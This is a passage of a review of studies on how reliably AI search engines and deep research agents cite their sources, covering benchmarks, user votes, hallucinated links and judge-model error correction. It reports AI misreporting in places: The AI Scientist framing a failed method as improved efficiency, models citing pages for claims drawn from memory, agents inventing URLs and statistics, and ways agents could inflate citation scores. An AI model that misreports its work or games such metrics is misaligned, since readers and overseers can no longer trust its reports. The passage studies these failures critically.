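Most of the audits so far relied on questions that researchers chose. Even when the Stanford audit used real Google queries, nobody could ask the people who had typed them which answer was better. Two larger studies collected conversations from users. In one, people asked whatever they liked and voted for the better of two answers. In the other, users donated their past conversations with chatbots.

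### What people ask

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website that sent each user's question to two anonymous models with web search. The user saw both answers side by side and could vote for one, call a tie or mark both as bad. Between March 18 and May 8, 2025, 11,650 people in 136 countries held 24,069 conversations and cast 12,652 votes. The models came from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI.

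GPT-4.1 sorted the Search Arena prompts by intent, and its labels agreed well with human ones. Only 19.3% were factual lookups. The rest were requests for summaries of several sources, analysis, recommendations, explanations, instructions, creative writing or help with a text. The average prompt had 57 words, compared with 16 in SimpleQA, the set of difficult factual questions that Oumi used to test AI Overviews. In samples of 100, 35% of the Search Arena prompts asked for recent information, compared with 7% of the SimpleQA questions.

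A benchmark of lookups therefore covers about a fifth of what these users wanted. Judging by the Stanford results for queries with short answers, that fifth is probably the easiest to cite. But people who visit a site for comparing AI models aren't typical searchers, and the largest group of English prompts, 22%, was about comparing technology.

### More citations win more votes

To estimate what made an answer win, Miroyan and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the results of pairwise contests into a strength score for each contestant, and added features of the answers to it. With one added feature, the probability that model *A* beats model *B* is:

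$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B + \beta z)}}$$

Here θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub> are the strengths of the two models, *z* is the standardised difference in the number of citations between their answers, and β is the effect of that difference. The same two models are compared many times, and the difference in citations varies between comparisons. If a model wins more often than usual when its answer has more citations, β is positive.

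Between two equally strong models, a lead of one unit on the standardised scale for citations would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 55% (β = 0.209). The same lead in length would raise it to about 58% (β = 0.334). Citations had the largest effect for requests for analysis and no significant effect for practical guidance such as debugging, perhaps because users can try out the instructions.

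Miroyan and colleagues then had a language model label each cited page in about 800 conversations as supporting the claim it was cited for, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Answers tended to get more votes when they had more supported claims (coefficient 0.29), and nearly as many more when they had more claims with irrelevant citations (0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that the mere presence of citations may sway users.

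Length is an obvious alternative explanation, because voters like long answers and a longer answer has room for more claims of every kind, including claims with irrelevant citations. The method can separate the effects of length and citations only if both are in the same equation. Miroyan and colleagues fit a version with length, citation count and type of source together, but they report the adjusted rankings and not the coefficient for citations. They describe the whole analysis as correlational. The label "irrelevant" may also include citations that partly support a claim, since the judge had no separate label for those.

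Experiments can settle the causal question because researchers control which citations people see. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed text from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Reference links raised trust in the text as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask their own questions and added zero, one or five citations to ChatGPT's replies. For some participants, the links were random ones taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but they trusted answers with random links less than those with valid ones. This differs from Li and Aral's result, possibly because a link about somebody else's question is easy to recognise as wrong, whereas an invented reference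 can look plausible.

Five citations earned no more trust than one in this experiment. That makes it more likely that part of the citation effect in Search Arena comes from the fuller answers that tend to accompany more links. Participants checked a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, just under 10%, and they trusted the answers they checked less. (Distrust may have prompted the checking.)

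### When systems search

The votes concern only the finished answer. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked at the steps before it. They recruited 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, who requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. The 171,264 conversations include the search results as well as the answers, and 84% are from ChatGPT.

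For a controlled comparison, the researchers took 1,000 opening messages from the ChatGPT conversations and sent them to one model from each company through its API. Half of these messages had led to a search in ChatGPT. A language model assigned the factuality scores below, which range from 1 to 5 and cover only the prompts for which each tested model ran a search. The real-use shares are calculated from the paper's counts.

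| Platform and laboratory model | Real turns with a search (%) | Laboratory prompts with a search (%) | Factuality with search | Same prompts, search off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GPT-5.3-chat | 6.1 | 14.0 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| Claude, Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 82.5 | 3.29 | 3.41 |
| Grok, Grok-4.3 | 5.6 | 76.6 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| DeepSeek, V4-flash | 4.8 | 58.4 | 3.13 | 2.50 |

The real-use shares are low partly because the conversations go back several years, to when searching was less common. Travel, weather and shopping questions led to searches most often, but programming and mathematics questions rarely did.

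The laboratory shares are weak evidence of how the consumer products behave. Five hundred of the prompts had triggered a search in ChatGPT, but GPT-5.3-chat searched for only 140 of the full 1,000. Companies give their models different instructions about when to search in different products. Amani and colleagues tested how much these instructions matter by swapping them between OpenAI models. The older o4-mini searched for 634 prompts under its own instructions and 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 under its own instructions and 169 under those of o4-mini, so the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

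Searching improved factuality for three of the four models and slightly lowered it for Claude, though that drop is too small to trust. On a sample of 30 answers, the judge came within one point of the human median only 67% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another on factuality about as often as chance would predict.

### Which pages support the claims

Amani and colleagues then split the answers into atomic claims and looked for support in a fixed order. They first checked the citation directly after the claim, then the other pages cited in the answer, then the pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. Claims with no support in any of these formed the last group.

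The first group, the only one that would count towards citation recall, contained 30–46% of claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, uncited search results supported another 14–53% of all claims in the answers, depending on the system and the setting. At least 15–20% of claims had no support anywhere.

The top of that range conflicts with another statement in the paper, that the citation directly after a claim accounts for the largest share of supported claims in both settings. Adjacent citations account for at most 46%, so the statement can't be true of a system whose uncited share is 53%. That system may be Grok in real use, which averaged only 0.7 citations per answer, but there isn't enough detail in the published text to confirm this.

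A language model also scored the factuality of each claim from 1 to 5:

| System | Own citation | Another cited page | Uncited search result | No support found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real use** | | | | |
| ChatGPT | 3.47 | 3.35 | 3.33 | 2.84 |
| Claude | 3.92 | 3.53 | 3.64 | 3.31 |
| Grok | 4.40 | 4.35 | 4.26 | 3.40 |
| DeepSeek | 4.17 | 4.31 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| **Laboratory** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 3.47 | 3.07 | 2.88 | 2.60 |
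| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.00 | 3.08 | 2.94 | 2.66 |
| Grok-4.3 | 3.41 | 3.23 | 3.11 | 2.86 |

Claims without support score lowest in every row, 0.25 to 1 point below claims that their own citation supports. This consistency is reassuring, given how weak the individual scores are. But the judge searched the web itself, so it would tend to mark down a claim if it found no page for it, even if the claim was true. The extracted claims also include opinions and predictions, which often have no page to support them. The scores can't be used to rank the platforms, because their users asked different questions and the paper is inconsistent about whether the same model judged every platform.

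Claims in the third group are somewhat less worrying for the reader, who gets a true or plausible statement with the wrong link or no link. In real use of ChatGPT, these claims scored almost as high as claims that another cited page supported. The publisher of the uncited page loses the credit. Amani and colleagues infer that the systems relied on these pages without naming them, but the data don't establish this. ChatGPT and Grok received over 40 search results per prompt on average, and with that many pages, some will agree with a claim that the model wrote from memory.

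### Whether the system used the page

A support check can't show whether the model read the page or whether the citation is faithful, meaning the page produced the sentence. Walters and colleagues recorded directly whether models read the pages. They collected 225 facts that had changed after February 16, 2026, such as footballers' clubs, company revenues and warnings on drug labels. Each fact has an outdated value, which a model may have learned in training, and a current one. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna with its live search, then tested it and six open-model configurations with a frozen list of ten results per fact, which always included a page with the current value.

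In the frozen setting, the share of searches after which a model opened no page ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for Qwen3-8B. Luna's share was 9.9%, compared with 53.6% when it used its live search, so how often a model opens pages depends heavily on the search tool. Answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. For sports facts, the open models gave outdated answers in 20.2% of the snippet-only cases.

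These pooled rates exaggerate the benefit of opening pages if weaker models also read less. Luna was slightly more accurate on open questions with live search (93.5%) than with the frozen list (91.8%), although it opened far fewer pages, so good snippets are sometimes enough. The earlier example of Gemma is better evidence that reading pages helps, because its errors disappeared when the researchers put the right page into its prompt. With the same help, Qwen3-8B still endorsed the outdated club in 8 of 49 cases. Measurements inside that model suggest that the page had an effect even in those cases. The current club ranked ahead of the old one for part of the computation, but the old one overtook it in the final layers.

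Support checks would have caught most of the outdated answers. The cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of the 33 cases where a model gave an outdated answer to a question that asked for sources. But an outdated answer passes the check if the cited page is old and agrees with it. The check also passes correct answers that the model never verified.

Two experiments test more directly whether a page produced a statement. Wallat and colleagues took short phrases that a model, Command R+, had already cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added them without context to other documents, and asked the same questions again. When the phrase came up again in the answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random and 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited. The researchers describe this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, but the figure only measures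 how often the model cited documents with planted phrases. It doesn't measure how many ordinary citations merely follow matching words.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models used the retrieved passages by changing facts in them. If the passages dated a film to 1982, for example, the researchers would change the year to 1950 in every passage and title and ask again. A model that answered 1950 had used the passages, while one that still answered 1982 had relied on memory. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

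The rate depends on how implausible the new date is. For one model, it was 4.6% when the researchers moved the date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. It is arguably sensible for a model to reject 1820 as a film's date, but it still shouldn't cite the passage for the date it gives instead.

In Abbas and colleagues' test, automatic support checkers did no better than chance at identifying claims made from memory. The edited passages gave a different date from the claims, which a careful reader would have noticed, so the result mainly shows that these checkers miss a wrong year. Abbas and colleagues explain the result differently, saying that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with it, which leaves a checker nothing to detect. That explanation doesn't fit their test, but it does fit ordinary use. If the page and the model's memory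 both give 1982, even a perfect support checker can't determine which of them the answer came from.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that researchers therefore have to look inside the model, and it traces citations to particular internal components. Outsiders can't do this with ChatGPT or Gemini, but they could combine two of the methods above. Walters and colleagues supplied a closed commercial model with their own frozen search results. Repeating this with altered dates would extend the test of Abbas and colleagues beyond small open models.

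### What a vote can show about reliability

Voters do respond to the content of answers. Miroyan and colleagues entered a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without search in their arena, where it lost 126 comparisons with search models, won 90 and tied 99. They also compared it with the version with search on a general chat site, where they hid the citations. Voters there had no overall preference but favoured the version with search on factual lookups, and the citations couldn't have influenced them because they were hidden.

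The user who votes is also the only person who knows why they asked the question. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is presumably legitimate, since an expert can't know that the user wanted a short answer or already knew the background.

User votes are a weak measure of accuracy. On 500 SimpleQA questions, ten of the search models scored between 89% and 93%, while their win rates in the arena ranged from 29% to 67%. GPT-4o mini answered 91.2% correctly and had the lowest win rate, while Perplexity's best reasoning model answered 91.8% correctly and won more than twice as often. Users evidently rewarded something other than accuracy on short facts. It may well have been real quality, because SimpleQA doesn't test analysis or recommendations and most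 models with search score near its ceiling.

Adjusting the votes for length, number of citations and type of source brings the models' scores closer together, especially among Perplexity's top three. The adjusted scores aren't necessarily fairer, because a thorough comparison of laptops needs more words and sources than a poor one, so the adjustment can remove credit for quality as well as for padding.

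Neither version reflects errors that the voter overlooked, and the low rate of checking in Ding and colleagues' experiment suggests that voters overlook most bad citations. So although a high win rate is good evidence that people like a system's answers, it is poor evidence that the sources support those answers. A fairer test would compare answers of similar length with the same number of citations but different levels of support. The Search Arena conversations are public, but Miroyan and colleagues checked support in only about 800 of them, which is probably too few to find enough matching pairs for each kind of question.

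## Long research reports and their citations

A deep research agent may run dozens of searches and then write several pages with a hundred links or more. The length alone makes the report hard to check. Even the best research mode in the DeepTRACE audit left about 15 statements per report unsupported, and a reader can't tell which ones. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that when an agent can produce a report in minutes, the hard part for a careful reader is tracing each claim back to its evidence.

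Reports also combine sources more often than short answers do. A sentence comparing congestion charges in five cities may need five pages, none of which supports it alone. Testing each page separately, as DeepTRACE does, would fail such a sentence. The grading instructions of *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark from November, allow several pages to support a claim jointly, as long as the judge doesn't supply missing premises. They also require separate verdicts on the citation and on the truth of the claim, so finding a better page later doesn't change the verdict on a bad citation.

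The work also passes through several stages (planning, searching, writing and sometimes review), and a mistake at one stage becomes the input of the next. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case involving The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. It was supposed to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network while keeping the accuracy. The method it tried increased both accuracy and computation, but the paper presented this as improved efficiency. A reviewing agent can easily miss such an error because it often sees the same evidence as the writer and checks only whether the draft agrees with it.

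### DeepResearch Bench: one score for the report, two for its citations

For *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked people with a PhD or long professional experience to write 100 research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. The tasks cover 22 subjects, in proportions that match about 44,000 research requests from the logs of a chatbot with web search.

To score the report, a judge model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) writes criteria for each task under four headings: comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability. It then grades both the report and a reference report on the same task:

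$$\text{quality} = 100 \times \frac{S_{\text{report}}}{S_{\text{report}} + S_{\text{reference}}}$$

A score of 50 means that an agent's report is as good as the reference report. Gemini's deep research agent wrote the reference reports and also took first place, with 48.9. Using one contestant's reports as the reference looks unfair to the others, but it probably didn't decide the ranking. When human experts graded four agents on the Chinese tasks, the agents' average scores had a correlation of 0.995 with the judge's.

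The citation check is a separate procedure:

1. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts each cited statement together with the address of its source.
2. If several statements with the same address give the same fact, the model keeps only one.
3. A tool downloads the text of each page.
4. The model decides whether the page supports the statement, yes or no.

For a task *t*, let *N<sub>u,t</sub>* be the number of pairs of statement and address, and *N<sub>s,t</sub>* the number that pass. Over all tasks *T*, the two scores are:

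$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{N_{s,t}}{N_{u,t}} \qquad \text{supported citations} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} N_{s,t}$$

A report without citations gets an accuracy of 0. Otherwise this is essentially citation precision, with each page judged separately.

Du and colleagues tested 16 systems in April and May 2025. Accuracy ranged from 39.4% to 94.0%, and the number of supported citations per report ranged from 4.4 to 111.2. The four deep research agents had accuracies between 78.0% and 90.2%. The fourth column below is an estimate based on the second and third.

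| System | Citation accuracy (%) | Supported citations per report | Unsupported citations per report | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 94.0 | 9.8 | 1 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7 | 32.5 | 2 | 40.7 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2 | 31.3 | 3 | 42.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6 | 8.2 | 2 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4 | 111.2 | 25 | 48.9 |
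| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0 | 40.8 | 12 | 47.0 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 39.4 | 8.4 | 13 | 40.2 |

Gemini's agent ranks third of the four deep research agents on accuracy but far ahead on the number of supported citations. Which score matters depends on what the reader wants to do. Someone who will quote a single claim needs a high chance that its citation supports it, so accuracy is the better guide. For a broad survey of a subject, Gemini's 111 supported citations may be more useful than Grok's 8, even if the reader has to find and discard about 25 unsupported ones. If nobody will check the report before passing it on, the number of unsupported citations probably matters most.

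Each score is also easy to inflate. An agent can raise its accuracy by citing sources only for its safest statements. It can raise its number of supported citations by writing more, or by citing three pages for one fact, since step 2 removes duplicates only when the address is the same.

### More searching, less support

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in their own research agent. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were on topic, but support ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 had no dead links, but the pages it cited supported only 47.7% of the claims.

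The researchers then varied the number of searches and other tool calls that two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scores for links and topics stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, which makes models mix up facts from different pages.

That may be right, but the scoring method could also contribute. A citation at the end of a passage counts for every uncited sentence before it, so a model that writes longer paragraphs after more research has more chances to fail. The sample size is also unclear. The paper reports 130 queries, but several of its success rates, such as 83.3% and 16.7%, are impossible with 130 queries and possible with 30.

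Onweller and colleagues also see a trade-off between the number of citations and their accuracy, but the DeepResearch Bench results don't show a general one. In those results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about four times as many supported citations as Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro and more than twice its citation accuracy.

### DRACO: what an expert would expect to find

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, grades reports against lists of what experts want to see, much as TREC does with its nuggets. Its 100 tasks began as requests to Perplexity Deep Research in September and October 2025. The researchers sampled requests where users had given a thumbs-down or shown other signs of dissatisfaction. A language model then removed personal details and made the requests more specific, so much of the wording is not the users' own. For example, one user's rough notes on industrial automation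 became a detailed assignment about Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025, including the contracts that Siemens and ABB had won there.

Twenty-six experts helped write the rubrics, which average 39 criteria per task. About half of the criteria concern facts, and about five concern citations. A judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet. Errors have negative weights, down to −500 for dangerous medical advice. The score is the total weight of the criteria met as a percentage of the total positive weight, with a minimum of zero.

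| Domain | Perplexity with Opus 4.6 | Perplexity with Opus 4.5 | Gemini Deep Research | OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | Claude Opus 4.6 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 90.2 | 86.0 | 83.5 | 66.7 | 88.6 |
| Academic | 82.8 | 80.2 | 72.7 | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| Medicine | 80.5 | 73.6 | 58.8 | 65.0 | 72.5 |
| Finance | 71.0 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 42.1 | 48.5 |
| General knowledge | 66.3 | 70.8 | 59.6 | 51.5 | 67.0 |
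| Shopping | 64.7 | 63.1 | 53.8 | 44.7 | 51.9 |
| Personal assistance | 63.8 | 68.5 | 61.9 | 49.4 | 55.2 |
| Technology | 63.1 | 66.6 | 56.8 | 46.3 | 53.2 |
| User-experience design | 62.4 | 60.3 | 50.8 | 51.9 | 54.3 |
| Hard-to-find facts | 58.1 | 68.4 | 62.8 | 54.5 | 66.2 |

Every system did well on law compared with its own average, but each domain has its own rubrics, so this doesn't prove that legal research is easier. There are also only ten tasks per domain on average. Changing the model inside Perplexity's agent raised its finance score by about 15 points and lowered its score on hard-to-find facts by 10. Both changes are larger than many of the gaps between companies.

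The best system overall, Perplexity with Opus 4.6, scored 90.3% for presentation, 67.9% for factual accuracy and 64.6% for citation quality. Nearly all the factual criteria are facts that the report should state, so omitting one lowers the score as much as getting it wrong. The 67.9% therefore doesn't mean that a third of the report was false. The citation criteria mostly reward citing primary documents, so that score measures the quality of the sources more than whether they support the report's claims.

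Perplexity designed the test, took the tasks from its own users and came first. Some of the design put it at a disadvantage, however. The tasks were based on requests that had left its users dissatisfied, and experts had to revise the rubric for any task on which Perplexity's agent scored above 90%, which happened for about 45% of tasks. The choice of competitors more clearly favored Perplexity. OpenAI's agents dated from June 2025, while Perplexity used Anthropic's newest model, and Claude was tested without Anthropic's own research mode because it had no API.

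Later models have scored higher. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a leaderboard last updated on June 23, lists 77.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, 80.4% for Opus 4.8 and 86.4% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic ran these tests, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Claude models seem to have improved steadily, but these scores can't be compared with Perplexity's 70.5%, because another company that used a Gemini judge gave Opus 4.8 only 58.8%. The leaderboard gives only overall scores, so it's unclear whether citations improved.

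### Links to pages that never existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested every link in ten systems' saved reports from DeepResearch Bench. They looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy means that the page once existed. If the archive had no copy, they counted the address as invented.

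| System | Links tested | Dead (%) | Probably invented (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8 | 3.0 |

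At these rates, a Gemini report contained about 15 invented addresses and an OpenAI report one or two. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent addresses more often than models with ordinary search (10.7% versus 4.8%). But this result mainly reflects Gemini, which supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than most of the search models.

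The researchers call their rates lower bounds, but that is doubtful. The archive doesn't contain every page, so a real page that disappeared without being archived would count as invented.

Invented addresses also affect the accuracy scores above. Du and colleagues' procedure allows only "support" or "not support" and doesn't specify how to label a dead link. If they excluded dead links, Gemini's accuracy over all its citations would be closer to 71% than to 81%.

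To compare fields, Rao and colleagues tested three newer models on questions written by experts in 32 fields. The rate of dead links, including links to pages that once existed, was highest for theology (11.4%), classical studies (11.1%) and medicine (10.8%), and lowest for business (5.4%). In medicine, the rate was 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For this comparison, the researchers collected links from the data that the search tools returned, which can include pages the answer never cited. The field rates may therefore reflect outdated search indexes more than the links a reader would click on.

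Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When the researchers gave the three models a tool for testing URLs, the share of dead links in each model's final answers fell below 1%.

Some later agents don't seem to need the help. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (August 2026) had seven research agents look for papers on calcium binding and report the measurements in them, five times each. Five of the agents, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, invented no references. But the extracted data matched the correct values only 39.9% of the time for Opus 4.8 and 37.1% for GPT-5.5. This was a single specialised task, but the result fits Onweller and colleagues' finding that a claim can be inaccurate even when its source is real.

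### Tracing errors to the stage where they arose

Most audits cover only the finished report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three open-source systems whose internal steps they could record: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. Each system divides the work among several agents. Searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

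The method compares each agent's sentences only with the material that the agent received, and gives each sentence one of six labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No citation needed | The sentence makes no claim that requires a source |
| No issues | The agent's material supports the sentence, and the right citations are attached |
| Hallucination | The agent's material doesn't fully support the sentence |
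| Uncited input | The sentence relies on material that had no citation when the agent received it |
| Uncited output | The material had a citation, but the agent dropped it |
| Insufficient citations | The sentence has citations, but they don't cover everything in it |

One AI-Q researcher wrote that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI, about 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited only PwC's press release. This is a case of insufficient citations because the press release mentions the $1 billion but not the percentage, which the researcher took from other documents without citing them. In another report, the orchestrator copied a point from Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders but lost the link to the letter, resulting in an uncited output.

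To find where an error began, the method starts with an unsupported sentence in the report and tests the agent that wrote it. If that agent handled its material correctly, the method moves back to the agent that supplied it, and so on until it finds a mistake or reaches a web page. Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
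|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall of the final report (%) | 58.7 | 28.5 | 7.1 |
| Orchestrator's sentences with a mistake (%) | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |
| Final errors traced to the orchestrator (%) | 84.7 | 52.6 | 100 |
| Hallucinations as a share of final errors (%) | 31 | 11 | 95 |

TrajectoryKit uses one small open model at every stage, and its orchestrator often attached made-up statistics to real sources. MS-Agent's orchestrator rarely invented anything, but it sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which readers can't open. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the strength of the model explains much of the difference, though they didn't test the same system with different models.

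In AI-Q, 70.8% of the researcher agents' sentences contained mistakes, but only 14.8% of the errors in the final report were attributed to those agents. The orchestrator may have left out many of the bad notes. The search for the source of an error also starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first mistake, so when both agents got something wrong, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator.

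Agents seem to make more mistakes when they combine pages. Those that summarised one page at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of their sentences or extracts, while the AI-Q component that summarised all the results of a search together had a mistake rate of 62.0%.

Hirsch and colleagues therefore replaced the researchers' notes in AI-Q with short extracts from single pages. Across 50 questions, citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%, while the quality of the reports barely changed. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall by about as much. With standard errors of three to four points, either gain in recall could be partly due to chance. With the extracts, about three in ten sentences that needed a source still lacked adequate support.

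## How far the scores can be trusted

Most support rates since the Stanford audit come from using a language model to classify whether a page supports a statement. Some of these classifications are wrong. Even the correct ones apply only to the answers the researchers collected, and an engine might give different citations a minute later or to someone who accesses it another way.

### Validations on different scales

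Researchers usually check an LLM judge against a small set of human labels. Four of the earlier audits published such a check, or something that resembles one:

| Audit | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Venkit and colleagues | Model and two annotators, 100 support judgements | Correlation of 0.62 |
| Xu and Iqbal | Model and two annotators who had settled their disagreements, 100 verdicts | 98 matched |
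| *SourceBench* | Model and the average of two students, 45 pages | Average errors of 0.37 to 0.91 points on a five-point scale |
| Liu and colleagues | Pairs of annotators, no model, 250 answers | 82.0% agreement on whether a citation supports its sentence |

The Stanford figure measures how much people disagree with one another, and no model is involved. That disagreement limits how well any judge can match a single annotator.

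A correlation of 0.62 could describe the same performance as 82% agreement, even though it looks much worse. If the judge and the annotators gave only yes-or-no answers and each answered yes half of the time, a correlation of 0.62 would mean that they agreed in 81% of cases. If each answered yes only 10% of the time, they would agree in about 93%. The second situation may be closer to DeepTRACE, where the judge compares every statement with every listed source and most pairs are probably unrelated.

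The 98 matches for AI Overviews are also less reassuring than they look, because Xu and Iqbal sampled 20 verdicts for each of their five labels, although the "clear" label covers 84.6% of all claims. The model was too generous in one of the 20 "clear" verdicts and one of the 20 "vague" ones. If neither claim had any support and the same error rates held for all verdicts with those labels, the published support rate of 89.0% would fall to about 84.5%. With only 20 verdicts checked, the true error rate for "clear" could be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%.

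The average errors in *SourceBench* don't show how often the judge is right. An average error of 0.91 points for freshness could mean that the judge is nearly always one point off, or that it is usually right and occasionally three points off.

### Correcting a judge's errors

A judge can make many mistakes and still produce nearly the right rate if the mistakes largely offset each other. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. The judge made 8 mistakes in one direction and 16 in the other, which moved the overall rate by only 4 points.

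Usually the errors don't cancel so well. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Applied to citations, it would pass 90% of the supported statements and 30% of the unsupported ones. For 1,000 statements, the result depends on how many really have support:

| True support (%) | Supported statements passed | Unsupported statements passed | Measured support (%) |
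|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 360 | 180 | 54 |
| 60 | 540 | 120 | 66 |
| 75 | 675 | 75 | 75 |
| 90 | 810 | 30 | 84 |

This judge makes bad engines look better and good engines look worse, so a real gap of 50 points between two engines (40% against 90%) appears as 30. Gaps between kinds of question shrink in the same way if the judge's error rates are the same for each kind.

To correct the measured rate, researchers need people to label some of the statements. Suppose the judge passes 66% of 1,000 statements. In a separate sample, annotators find 100 supported statements, of which the judge passed 90, and 100 unsupported ones, of which it passed 30. The formula that Agnoli and colleagues used for medical AI Overviews then recovers the true rate:

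$$\frac{0.66 + 0.70 - 1}{0.90 + 0.70 - 1} = 0.60$$

The correction widens the margin of error. With the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, the corrected rate is between about 50% and 70%, whereas the uncorrected 66% has a misleadingly narrow margin of about 3 points. Even judging an unlimited number of statements would only reduce the corrected margin to about 8 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, then adding more of whichever kind reduces the uncertainty faster.

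Very small samples can make the correction useless. For one film catalogue, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three human labels for items outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The human labels may also be biased towards the judge's verdicts. That study's labelling form showed annotators the judge's verdict, and in the TREC assessor study people agreed with GPT-4o more often when they saw its grade first. If annotators copy some of the judge's mistakes, the correction will be too small.

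Lee and colleagues show that one correction can serve several engines if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, argues that researchers should test this assumption for each system, because small differences in the judge's error rates can badly distort a comparison.

In an invented example, two answer engines both have 60% support. One copies its sources, so the judge marks 95% of its supported statements as supported. The other paraphrases, and the judge marks only 80% as supported. Specificity is 80% for both. The measured rates are 65% and 56%, a false gap of 9 points. If the researchers correct both rates with the average sensitivity of 87.5%, they get 67% and 53%, and the gap grows to 13 points. Correcting each rate with that engine's own sensitivity would give 60% for both.

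Fiedler found a real example when two judges graded two small models' answers to exam questions. In biology, the judge Mistral Large was barely better than guessing on one model's answers but much better on the other's. Applying the same correction to both models' biology scores gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

Researchers often have to assume that a judge's error rates on labelled examples also hold for other kinds of examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had GPT-5.4 decide whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and rejected 91 of 94 pairs that were not similar, and the paper's intervals include the uncertainty of both rates. But none of the labelled pairs came from two human reviewers, so the correction for human pairs relies on the untested assumption that the same rates apply. An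 auditor who labels only factual lookups and then uses those error rates to correct the results for debate questions makes the same kind of assumption.

### Changes from run to run

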